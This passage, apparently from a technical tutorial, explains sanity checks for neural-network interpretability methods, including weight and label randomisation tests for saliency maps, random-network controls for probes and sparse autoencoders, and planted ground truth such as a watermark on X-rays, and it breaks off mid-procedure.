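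Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result. In a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, the bird's outline was still visible after several steps, and the measures that ignore signs stayed high. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the input. To see why this matters, suppose a row of four pixels has the values 0, 0, 5 and 9.

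| | Gradients | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 2, −1, 3, −2 | 0, 0, 15, −18 |
| Random network | −1, 4, −2, 3 | 0, 0, −10, 27 |

Every sign has flipped, but a map that shows only the size of the scores is dark on the left and bright on the right in both cases. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed the effect by multiplying real pictures by random numbers. The structure of the picture dominated the result, especially when the background was mostly black, as in MNIST digits.

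### Retraining on shuffled labels

The second test shuffles the labels of the training pictures, so a handwritten 7 may be labelled 2. A new network of the same design trains on these pictures until it gives the shuffled label for more than 95% of them. It can do this only by memorising them, and on new pictures it does no better than guessing. The researcher compares its saliency maps for new pictures with those of a network trained on the true labels. Both networks are fully trained, so the test isolates how much the maps depend on the real connection between pictures and labels. Adebayo and colleagues ran it on MNIST and Fashion MNIST.

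Gradient and GradCAM maps again changed considerably. Guided Backpropagation maps also changed visibly this time, but they still marked most of the digit as evidence for the network's answer. Integrated gradients maps changed sign in many places but kept the digit's shape. The researchers thought an analyst could easily mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation, even though the network had only memorised its training set.

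### Why a map can look right without a trained network

An edge detector marks abrupt changes in an image's brightness, using no network and no training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps for three photographs and found a striking resemblance, closest for Guided Backpropagation and its variants. Objects usually have sharp outlines, so an edge detector will trace a butterfly's wings whether or not any classifier can recognise a butterfly. Viewers who expect the classifier to use the wings will then think a saliency map that traces them confirms it.

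A simple network shows how a saliency method can trace edges. The network slides one three-by-three filter of random weights over the picture, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results. A pixel's gradient is the sum of the weights applied to it at the positions where the ReLU is on. In an evenly coloured area, the nine ReLUs that cover a pixel are all on or all off, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge, some are on and some are off, so the gradient differs from its surroundings. The edges therefore stand out in the map even though the filter is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in networks with many such layers, but they don't prove it.

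### What a failure and a pass prove

If a method gives the same map whatever the weights are, it gives the same map for a network that relies on the leaf and one that ignores it. The method is therefore unsuitable for debugging or for answering any other question about what a network has learned. It might still reveal something about the network's architecture, since even an untrained network processes pictures in a particular way.

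However, an experiment never tries all possible weights. It shows only that two maps of certain pictures are similar. This similarity is evidence that the method ignores the weights, but it could have other causes, and most of the later dispute is about those.

A pass proves much less than a failure. A program could use the weights to seed a random-number generator and return the resulting noise as its map. Changing a single weight would change the whole map, so the program would pass with an excellent score, yet its maps would explain nothing. The plain gradient also passes, although it assigned no importance to the only feature of the one-input network *f*. Sarpong and Commey therefore describe both tests as necessary but not sufficient.

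### The choice of pictures and networks

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the test's outcome depends on the task. An MNIST picture contains only a digit on an empty background, so a random network may well respond to the digit. The correct map for a trained network also highlights the digit. The two maps can therefore be similar and both be right. The task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which pictures the researcher uses to compare the maps.

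Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should use a different part of the picture from a random one. In the simplest, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from cut ones. For a whole digit, Guided Backpropagation produced clearly different maps for the trained network and the random one.

In another task they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify the added shape and another the digit, each with 99% accuracy. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and neither trained network's maps resembled the random network's. The last task used pairs of small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso beside a baboon, in which only the espresso determined the label. The trained network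 reached about 77% accuracy. For this network, both methods highlighted only the espresso, but they highlighted both pictures for a random network and for one that had not been trained on the pairs.

These results refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the weights, but they don't show that its maps of ordinary photographs are reliable. Yona and Greenfeld support their case with example maps rather than similarity scores, although judging by eye is less risky when one knows which object determines the label. They conclude that the test is too weak to justify preferring the plain gradient to Guided Backpropagation, since both pass it when the task is suitable.

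In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) randomised three networks that locate and name objects in photographs, and concluded that the outcome depended more on the network than on the explanation method. One network, EfficientDet-D0, contains no ReLUs, so Guided Backpropagation has no negative values to remove there and behaves like the plain gradient. In another, Faster R-CNN, randomisation produced a checkerboard pattern in the maps, which raised the SSIM score even when the pattern had shifted across the picture. There is no agreed threshold for how much a map must change, so the researchers could count all the methods as passing because their maps changed, and also describe some of the Faster R-CNN maps as failures.

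### Noise and surviving features

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) starts from a conflict between two kinds of test. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly under randomisation. But when the researchers blurred patches of the picture in order of the scores each method gave them, these methods identified the patches that mattered to the network's output much better than the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients did. The researchers acknowledge that blurred pictures may be unlike the training data, so this result doesn't settle which methods are more faithful. Five of the six researchers had also helped to introduce LRP, but their two main explanations for the conflict can be checked independently.

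The first concerns the similarity measure. For a patch of two maps *A* and *B*, the relevant part of SSIM is:

[(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

Here μ is a map's average in the patch, σ² is its variance, σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and the second factor is close to C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂), which is tiny when the variances are much larger than C₂. A noisy method therefore seems highly sensitive to the weights. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, so part of their good result in 2018 may have come from noise rather than from what the network had learned.

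The other explanation is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no layer above them can respond to it either, whatever its weights. In an experiment with the classifier VGG-16, Binder and colleagues randomised the upper layers. Both before and after they did so, the LRP maps highlighted facial features, a fish's outline and a golf ball, but not the lake or the grass.

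Strong activations also tend to remain important after randomisation. Suppose a unit receives two equally large groups of activations, one at least five times as strong as the other, and multiplies each activation by a random weight. By the researchers' formula, the chance that the weak group outweighs a positive contribution from the strong group is at most about 6%. The theorem covers a single unit, but the maps for whole networks are consistent with it. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry activity past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet categories remained correlated with the original scores, so a faithful map should not have changed completely.

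They still accept that an explanation should depend on the weights. They advise using the test only to establish whether randomisation affects a method's maps, not to rank methods by how much the maps change.

### Repaired tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the weight test. They first examined the order in which layers are randomised. Randomising a single layer, whether at the top or the bottom, cut accuracy on ImageNet to about 0.1%, the level of guessing. But the maps, including those of Guided Backpropagation, changed more when randomisation started at the bottom. This fits the account of Binder and colleagues, in which a network with a random top layer gives useless outputs that still depend on largely the same visual features as before.

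Smooth MPRT, the first repaired version of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT), reduces the effect of noise by averaging the maps for 50 slightly noisy copies of a picture before comparing the trained and randomised networks. Gradient-based methods lost part of their advantage under this test. On VGG-16, the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34, so noise explains some of the gap but apparently not most of it.

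Efficient MPRT does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores in each map into 100 bins and calculates their entropy, which is low when most scores fall into a few bins and high when they are spread evenly. The result is the relative increase in entropy after complete randomisation:

(entropy of the random network's map − entropy of the trained network's map) / entropy of the trained network's map

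If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the result is 0.25. The reasoning is that a randomised network should produce a less informative map. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods in this test, reversing the 2018 ranking. But entropy doesn't depend on where the scores are. If all the brightness moved from the butterfly to an equally large leaf, the map would change completely, but the result would still be zero.

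Hedström and colleagues also scored the tests themselves on whether their results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones, with 1 as the ideal. In all 16 comparisons, one of the repaired tests scored highest. The improvement was modest, with the original test scoring between 0.52 and 0.69 and Efficient MPRT between 0.55 and 0.74. Randomly generated maps, which should rank last, sometimes ranked above those of GradCAM, SmoothGrad (which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of a picture) or a version of LRP. Every method's maps changed to some degree under randomisation, so every method passed the yes-or-no version of the test.

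### Results on current vision models

Researchers still use the weight test in 2026, and the choice of similarity measure still affects the result. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applied the test to SplitLRP, a new variant of LRP, by randomising the last three layers of VGG-16. Rank correlation was about 1.00 and edge similarity about 0.99, which suggests that randomisation had little effect on the maps. SSIM was only about 0.45 to 0.56, which suggests that it did affect them.

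*qZACH-ViT* (2026) found a similar conflict in a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a set of patches. After complete randomisation, the network's built-in map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original, where 1 means the two maps are proportional. But the rank correlation between patches had turned negative, and the brightest tenth of the patches overlapped hardly more than by chance. Cosine similarity is misleading for smooth maps with only positive scores. For example, the maps (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, even though they rank the patches in opposite orders.

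*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) relied on visible change in the maps of another vision transformer, the kind of judgement the original study warned about. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) also compares the calculations behind the maps. It traces the routes by which gradients and LRP pass credit back through a network and measures how far these routes differ between two networks. The routes separated trained from randomised networks even when the maps looked alike. A method may therefore depend on the weights at every step even when a reader can't tell this from the map alone.

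A map that depends more on the weights isn't necessarily closer to what experts expect either. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, compared 11 networks on X-rays and photographs of pets. Networks pretrained on other pictures generally produced maps that depended more on their learned weights, but these maps did not consistently fall inside the regions people had marked. The networks may have used something outside those regions, so the mismatch alone doesn't show that the maps were wrong.

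### What remains of the 2018 verdicts

The rule for rejecting a method and the warning about visual inspection have both held up, and critics accept the rule. The verdicts on individual methods need more qualification.

Guided Backpropagation depends on what a network has learned, as the tasks with two objects show. But in a photograph with one prominent object, its map may look much the same for a trained and an untrained network, in which case it is poor evidence that training made the object important. The gradient still passes the test, but this is no reason to prefer it, because noise can improve a method's score on the test. Binder and colleagues report that Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, found that their method passes if the comparison keeps the signs. People who look at a map of absolute scores do not see those signs, so the original warning still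 applies to them.

For the butterfly photograph, a researcher could randomise every layer of the classifier several times and make a signed map each time. If the leaf is always about as bright as in the original map, with the same signs, its brightness is no evidence that training taught the network to use leaves. If the leaf is bright only for the trained network, training has affected the map, but the method may still have attributed to the leaf an effect that came from the wings.

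Random networks also give an imperfect estimate of the false-alarm rate in Bayes' rule. An untrained network may respond to the leaf because the leaf is large and bright, in which case a map that marks the leaf would be correct. A fairer comparison would use a trained network known to ignore the leaf.

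## Random controls for probes and sparse autoencoders

Some explanation methods work on a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. Using these methods, a researcher might report that a language model represents the sentiment of a film review, or that a particular pattern of activations stands for legal terms. Randomised networks can serve as a control here too, but their activations retain much of the information in the input, so a method that finds something in them is not always mistaken.

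### Reading a property off activations

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from a model's activations. To look for sentiment, a researcher runs reviews labelled positive or negative through a language model, records the activations at one layer and trains the probe to predict the labels from them. The model's own weights stay fixed. Most probes are linear:

probability of "positive" = σ(*w₁h₁* + *w₂h₂* + … + *wₙhₙ* + *b*)

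Here *h₁* to *hₙ* are the activations, the probe learns the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on reviews it was not trained on.

A probe's high accuracy shows that a weighted sum of the activations can extract the information, but not that the model uses it. Suppose a layer of the butterfly network has one activation for wings and one for leaves, and the output depends only on the first. A probe can read the leaf from the second activation with perfect accuracy, even though changing that activation would never change the output. Real networks can easily retain such unused information, because much of it arrives with the input and training doesn't necessarily remove it.

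### Sentiment in an untrained network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* looked for sentiment in the language model BERT with all its weights random. The experiment used 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. For each sentence and layer, it averaged the activations over all tokens (the words or pieces of words the model processes). It then found the principal components of these averages (the directions in which they vary most) and correlated each component with the sentiment labels.

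Several correlations had a *p*-value below 0.05. A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real relationship. In 200 tests of unrelated quantities, about 10 would fall below 0.05 by chance. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.00025 for 200 tests. The paper deliberately omits the correction to imitate the dead-fish brain scans, and says the correlations would probably not remain significant with it.

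A simple probe on the same random network also did better than guessing. Even a random network gives each word its own arbitrary but consistent numbers, so the average for a review depends on the words in it, and a probe can learn which numbers go with "awful" and which with "delightful". The probe's success shows that the activations contain information about sentiment, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned to work out sentiment.

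### Comparing a probe with randomised networks

The paper therefore proposes comparing a trained network with randomised ones instead of with guessing. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to *B* randomised versions, and gives each a score, such as the accuracy of its probe. Then:

*p* = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (*B* + 1)

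If 3 out of 100 randomised networks do at least as well as the trained one, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. Adding 1 to both the count and the total keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen threshold, however many randomised networks are used. The smallest possible *p* is about 0.048 with 20 randomised networks and about 0.0099 with 100. The test is practical even for large models because it doesn't require retraining them. Someone who tests every layer still needs to correct for the number of tests.

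The paper tried this on three tasks, with 100 randomised networks for each. In the first, probes predicted the sentiment of 1,000 IMDb sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than chance, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the randomised networks. At a threshold of 5%, a layer fails the test when at least five of the 100 randomised networks match it. The accuracy of these probes is therefore poor evidence that BERT learned about sentiment, although it may still have learned something, since its advantage over the randomised networks grew in the later layers.

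The second task was to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, in 500 sentences. Only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the randomised networks, and by a much smaller margin than over a baseline that always chose the most common answer. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech. Much of it is available from the individual tokens, since a word like "the" is nearly always an article, and random layers preserve this information.

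In the third task, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m, a small open language model. This time the control kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before any further processing, and randomised the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates (*R²* ≈ 0.45), roughly 100 standard deviations better than guessing. After the random layers, the figure was about 38%. The last layers of the trained model beat this baseline by about 25 standard deviations, although the paper describes the improvement as slight. A slight improvement can equal that many standard deviations if the randomised networks all gave very similar results. A researcher who compared the model only with guessing might have credited its layers with geographic information that was largely present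 in the embeddings.

Different controls therefore answer different questions:

| Control | Question |
|---|---|
| Randomise all the weights | Could the network's design and the input data produce this result without any learning? |
| Randomise everything except the embeddings | Was the information already in the embeddings? |
| Randomise one block of layers | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
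| Rotate the activations at random | Does the result depend on individual neurons, or only on how the activations lie relative to one another? |
| Use a copy saved partway through training | Did the property appear early or late in training? |
| Shuffle the labels | Could the probe reach this score by fitting accidental patterns? |

Some controls do not suit some methods. Rotating the activations is an uninformative control for a linear probe, because a probe with correspondingly rotated weights reaches the same accuracy. Even when a probe beats all the relevant controls, the result shows only that training the model made the property easier to read, not that the model uses it.

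### How a sparse autoencoder works

With a probe, the researcher has to name the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces its own list of candidates. Researchers developed SAEs for language models because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations and using only a few features at a time. An SAE tries to recover these directions. It is itself a small network, and it rebuilds an activation vector *x* as a weighted sum:

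*x̂* = *z₁d₁* + *z₂d₂* + … + *zₘdₘ* + *b*, where *z* = *f*(*Wx* + *c*)

The second formula is the encoder. It multiplies *x* by a matrix of weights *W*, adds constants *c* and applies a function *f*, such as ReLU, that sets most of the results to zero. The remaining values *z* determine how much of each direction *d* goes into the reconstruction *x̂*. The directions and the constant *b* form the decoder. Researchers call each of the *m* units a latent, and *m* is usually many times the number of activations. Training adjusts all these weights to minimise the average of:

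‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(|*z₁*| + |*z₂*| + … + |*zₘ*|)

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity in the latents. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Some designs limit the number of active latents directly. TopK keeps only the *k* strongest for each input, BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

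For example, suppose the activation vector is (1.2, 1.6), the direction (1, 0) stands for "red", (0, 1) for "square" and (0.6, 0.8) for "red square". The SAE can rebuild the vector exactly with 1.2 of "red" and 1.6 of "square", at a penalty of 2.8λ, or with 2 of "red square", at a penalty of 2λ. Training therefore favours the single "red square" latent. But the later layers of the model may use colour and shape separately, in which case that latent misdescribes how the model works.

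*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, argues that this is a general problem. Methods that analyse only activations tend to find "features of the activations", which describe statistical patterns and may differ from the features that the model's own computations use. Some people discussing the post replied that a readable description is useful even if it doesn't match those features. Such a description can tell a researcher what information is present, but it helps less with deciding whether a surprising latent reveals an unexpected computation or misrepresents an ordinary one.

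### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers usually have a language model label them. The model reads texts in which a latent is active and describes what they have in common. Researchers then test how well the description predicts where the latent is active in other texts. A high score may not show that the SAE has found something the network learned.

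Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained SAEs on the original models and on several randomised versions. One version had random weights throughout, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. Another kept the trained embeddings, and a third was the model before training. As a further control, they replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh noise every time the token occurred, so that no token had a consistent embedding.

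To score a description, the researchers marked tokens in example texts and asked a language model which examples were marked correctly. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The noise control had all the trained weights but lacked the consistent words that the randomised models kept, so the scores depended much more on consistent words in the input than on training. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider in the smallest models.

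However, Heap and colleagues did separate the trained models from the randomised ones with a different measure, entropy, which shows how widely each latent's activity is spread over different tokens. A latent that responds only to "file" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in the later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise like this. A latent that responds to many different tokens and still has an accurate description is more convincing evidence of abstraction than high entropy alone, which the noise control also had.

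Critics and defenders of SAEs disagree less about this experiment than the paper's title might suggest. In the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one participant argued that latents for single tokens explain the high scores, since "activates on this token" is the easiest description to write and check. The discussion also cites a control that Anthropic ran in 2023 on a one-layer language model with random weights. Many of the latents responded to single tokens, such as "span" and "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code, and Anthropic's researchers could not find interpretations of these that made much sense. Heap and colleagues likewise say that SAEs may well capture more in trained models than in random ones, and they limit their criticism to the average scores.

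### What random networks inherit from their input

Heap and colleagues give two possible reasons why a random network would contain anything for an SAE to find. First, the structure may come from the input. Suppose the input is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is a list of feature values, most of them zero, and the columns of the matrix *D* are the features' directions. A layer that multiplies by a random matrix *W* outputs *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. The directions have changed, but *z* is the same and just as sparse. An SAE trained on the output may therefore recover features of the text that the layer has only passed on.

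The second possibility is that random networks create sparse structure of their own. The researchers fed sparse artificial data and random noise into an untrained two-layer network. SAEs could describe the sparse inputs with much less activity than the noise, but there was little difference between the network's outputs for the two. Representations of real words also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through such a network. The researchers leave open which of the two possibilities matters more in language models.

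If the first reason is important, results should depend on the kind of data. Heap and colleagues mention an earlier study of networks trained on chess games, in which SAEs found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They point out that many meaningful features of language, such as the word "serendipitous", are rare, so a sparse description of text will tend to line up with meaning even if the network is untrained. A useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare. It may therefore be easier in chess than in language to tell features the network learned from features inherited from the data.

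### A synthetic test with 3,200 known features

Training an SAE on a random network shows what it produces when the network has learned nothing, but not whether it would recover the right features if they were there. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this with artificial activations in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation vector by summing about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time, so that the settings matched the data.

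The researchers measured reconstruction by explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²) / (average of ‖*x* − mean of *x*‖²)

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the SAE does no better than always outputting the average vector. To measure recovery, they found the latent closest in direction to each true feature and calculated the cosine similarity of the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

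In the simpler version, all the features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a hierarchical design called Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a match with similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the data contained enough information to find them. The other designs learned different directions that also reconstructed the vectors fairly well.

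In the other version, the features varied in frequency, as they seem to in real models. The most common appeared about once in 16 vectors and the rarest about once in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Given these frequencies, the most common 8% of the features make up about 55% of all feature appearances, which partly explains how so few features can account for so much of the variance. An SAE can therefore reconstruct much of the data while missing nearly all the rare features, which may be the ones that someone looking for an unexpected computation wants to find.

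These features occurred independently of one another, which is unrealistic. Korznikov and colleagues also tried the four designs on SynthSAEBench, artificial data with correlated features. TopK again did best. With 20 active latents, its average best similarity was 0.64, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the others. Here the ranking by explained variance matched the ranking by recovery. Explained variance may therefore help compare designs on the same data, even though a high value doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features.

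### Sparse autoencoders with frozen random parts

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions in which they restricted training. In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder directions keep their random starting values, and training changes only the encoder. In the frozen-encoder version, the weights that determine what activates each latent stay random, and training changes only the thresholds and the decoder. In the soft-frozen decoder version, each decoder direction can change as long as its cosine similarity to its starting direction stays at least 0.8. In the main experiment, each SAE had 73,728 latents and used activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google.

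To test interpretability, the researchers had a language model describe 200 latents and use each description to predict which of 100 texts would activate the latent. They report average accuracies of 0.87 for the partly frozen SAEs and 0.90 for the fully trained ones. Among the partly frozen SAEs, the one with a soft-frozen decoder did best. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7.

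The probing test picks the latent that best separates two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and trains a probe on that latent alone. The causal editing test transfers latent values from one word to another. For example, after an edit from "Tokyo" to "Paris", the model should say that Paris is in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone. For BatchTopK with about 160 active latents, the averages over three training runs were:

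| Type of SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's summary reports scores of 0.69 for frozen SAEs and 0.72 for trained SAEs on probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on editing. The two frozen scores come from different frozen SAEs, and no single one matched the trained SAE on every test. Across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing, and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs of each SAE, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the two kinds are equal. The frozen SAEs came surprisingly close on some tests, but the paper's claim that they "match" trained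 SAEs is too strong for the results as a whole.

The frozen SAEs could still learn, because training can adjust about 170 million encoder weights even when the decoder is frozen. A soft-frozen decoder can learn more, because a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can reach a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). By comparison, two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of aligning fully with a given feature, but it can align partly. A stricter limit of 0.95 reduces the reachable similarity to about 0.31. Under that limit, the probing score fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, so most of the performance doesn't seem to depend on the decoder's freedom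 to move.

### Two readings of a near-tie

When a trained SAE and a partly random one get nearly the same score, the trained one may have learned little of value, or the score may not measure what it learned. Both were true in the synthetic study with varied frequencies, where three designs missed most of the features and explained variance did not reflect that TopK had found many more.

An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 on the editing test, because it would fail to change the target fact but leave all the others alone. At a later layer of Gemma-2-2B, every version of BatchTopK, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.51. Since no version clearly did better than making no edit, this near-tie is weak evidence about random directions. The probing test has a different weakness. It selects the best of 73,728 latents, and in such a large collection some are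 likely to correlate with sentiment by chance.

Researchers can check a score by applying it to SAEs whose quality they already know, such as those trained on artificial data. If the score separates good SAEs from bad ones there but rates a trained SAE and its random control the same on a real model, the trained SAE probably learned little. If it also fails to separate good from bad on the artificial data, the score is at fault. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited scores in a similar way and found that two common ones should not be used at their standard settings. A second, different measure can also help. For the random transformers, entropy differed where the labelling scores had not, which suggests that those scores were insensitive to the difference.

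Another check is to retrain the SAE and see which features reappear. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, with 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. A latent that appears in just one run may still describe something real, since there can be several good ways to divide up the same activations. But its presence depends partly on luck, so that one run is a weak basis for a surprising claim about the model. Agreement between runs is stronger evidence, though it could also come from patterns in the text. Repeating the comparison on a randomised model would show how much of it does.

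One can also check whether a latent stays active when the wording of a text changes but the meaning does not. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this for TopK SAEs on GPT-2. Raising the number of active latents from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction, but the chance that a rare latent stayed active after a paraphrase fell from about 65% to 50%. Many of these latents barely ranked among the *k* that the SAE keeps, so a small change could push them out. If a latent labelled "sarcasm" turned off after a paraphrase, that would be a reason to doubt the label, though some rare latents may properly respond to a particular wording.

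A latent could pass all these checks and still play no part in the model's output. To find out, researchers have to change the latent while the model is running and see whether the output changes as the label predicts, as several participants in the discussion of the Apollo Research post recommend. One reply points out that changing a direction merely close to the one the model uses would also affect the output. A successful change is therefore good evidence that the model uses that direction or one close to it, but weaker evidence that the SAE has found the exact feature.

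## Classifiers built so that the right explanation is known

Running a method on an untrained network shows what the method produces when the network has learned nothing. To check whether a method finds what a network has learned, researchers need a network whose correct explanation they already know. They can make one by planting a ground truth, which means building a feature into the training data or a restriction into the network. They then look for the planted feature or restriction in the explanation. The hard part is making sure the network uses what they planted.

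### Ground truth in the data and in the model

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish two meanings of "ground truth". Ground truth in the data means the features that determine the correct label. Ground truth in the model means the features that influence the model's prediction, even if the model has learned the wrong relationship. Suppose a beak and a pair of wings together define a species of cartoon bird, but no other species in the collection has that beak. A network can then learn to identify the bird from the beak alone. If it does, the wings are part of the ground truth in the data but not of the ground truth in the model.

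An explanation should match what the model has learned. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) points out that a model is not guaranteed to have learned the pattern in its dataset. If an explanation disagrees with that pattern, either the model or the explanation method may therefore be at fault.

To obtain ground truth about the model, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues remove one part of the input at a time and measure how the output changes:

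importance of part *j* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without part *j*)

If removing the wings lowers the score for a species from 0.9 to 0.3, the wings have an importance of 0.6. Cutting the wings out of a photograph would leave a hole unlike anything in the training data. The procedure avoids this by building on FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-drawn birds assembled from interchangeable parts. The computer can draw the background behind the wings, and the training set already includes birds with missing parts. The model doesn't have to be accurate, because the procedure measures what the model responds to, whether or not it should.

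The researchers applied the idea to bird silhouettes, to time series traced from the silhouettes' outlines, and to tables of numbers. They scored nine explanation methods on how well each matched the ground truth, with 1 being a perfect match. No method averaged more than 0.38 on silhouettes or 0.52 on time series. On tables, the plain gradient scored 0.98 and integrated gradients 0.64.

The gradient does well on tabular data largely because the test "removes" a feature by lowering it by a hundredth of its range, which makes the ground truth nearly the gradient by definition. Integrated gradients instead measures the change from a baseline of zero. Removing one part at a time can also miss substitutes. If a network recognises a species by either its beak or its wings, removing only one leaves the score unchanged, so both get an importance of zero even though the network uses them.

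Another option is to build a model whose workings are readable from the start. *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods* (2023) sets the weights of an image classifier by hand, so that training cannot introduce unknown quirks. The resulting network is simpler than the ones people usually want to explain.

### A watermark that is right 95% of the time

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 X-rays, 500 with cancer and 500 without. A watermark appears on 475 of the cancer X-rays and 25 of the others, so a network that used only the watermark would label 950 correctly. An engineer trains a network that reaches 96% accuracy on new X-rays from the same source. In her saliency map for a watermarked cancer X-ray, the area of the watermark is dark.

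An explanation that leaves the watermark dark is correct if the network relies on tumours, even though the watermark predicts the label so well in the data. The network may have learned to recognise tumours, and if tumours alone allow 96% accuracy, the network's accuracy doesn't show which of the two it uses.

The engineer therefore needs a check that doesn't involve the map. She can take 200 unwatermarked X-rays that the network correctly labels healthy, add the watermark and run the network again. If 184 of them (92%) switch to "cancer", the network relies on the watermark. If only 6 (3%) switch, it relies on it very little.

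The engineer should also remove the watermark from the X-ray that the map explains. A network that answers "cancer" when it sees either a tumour or a watermark would change its answer when a watermark is added to a healthy X-ray, but might not change it when the watermark is removed from an X-ray with an obvious tumour. If removing the watermark lowers the cancer score from 0.95 to 0.20, the watermark mattered to this prediction, and a map that leaves it dark is wrong.

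| Effect of the watermark on this prediction | Map marks the watermark | Map leaves it dark |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Correct on this point | Misreport |
| None | Misreport | Correct on this point |
| Nobody has checked | Undecided | Undecided |

### Leaving the network nothing else to learn from

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, arrange the training data so that the network's accuracy serves as the check. For a task with two classes, the procedure is:

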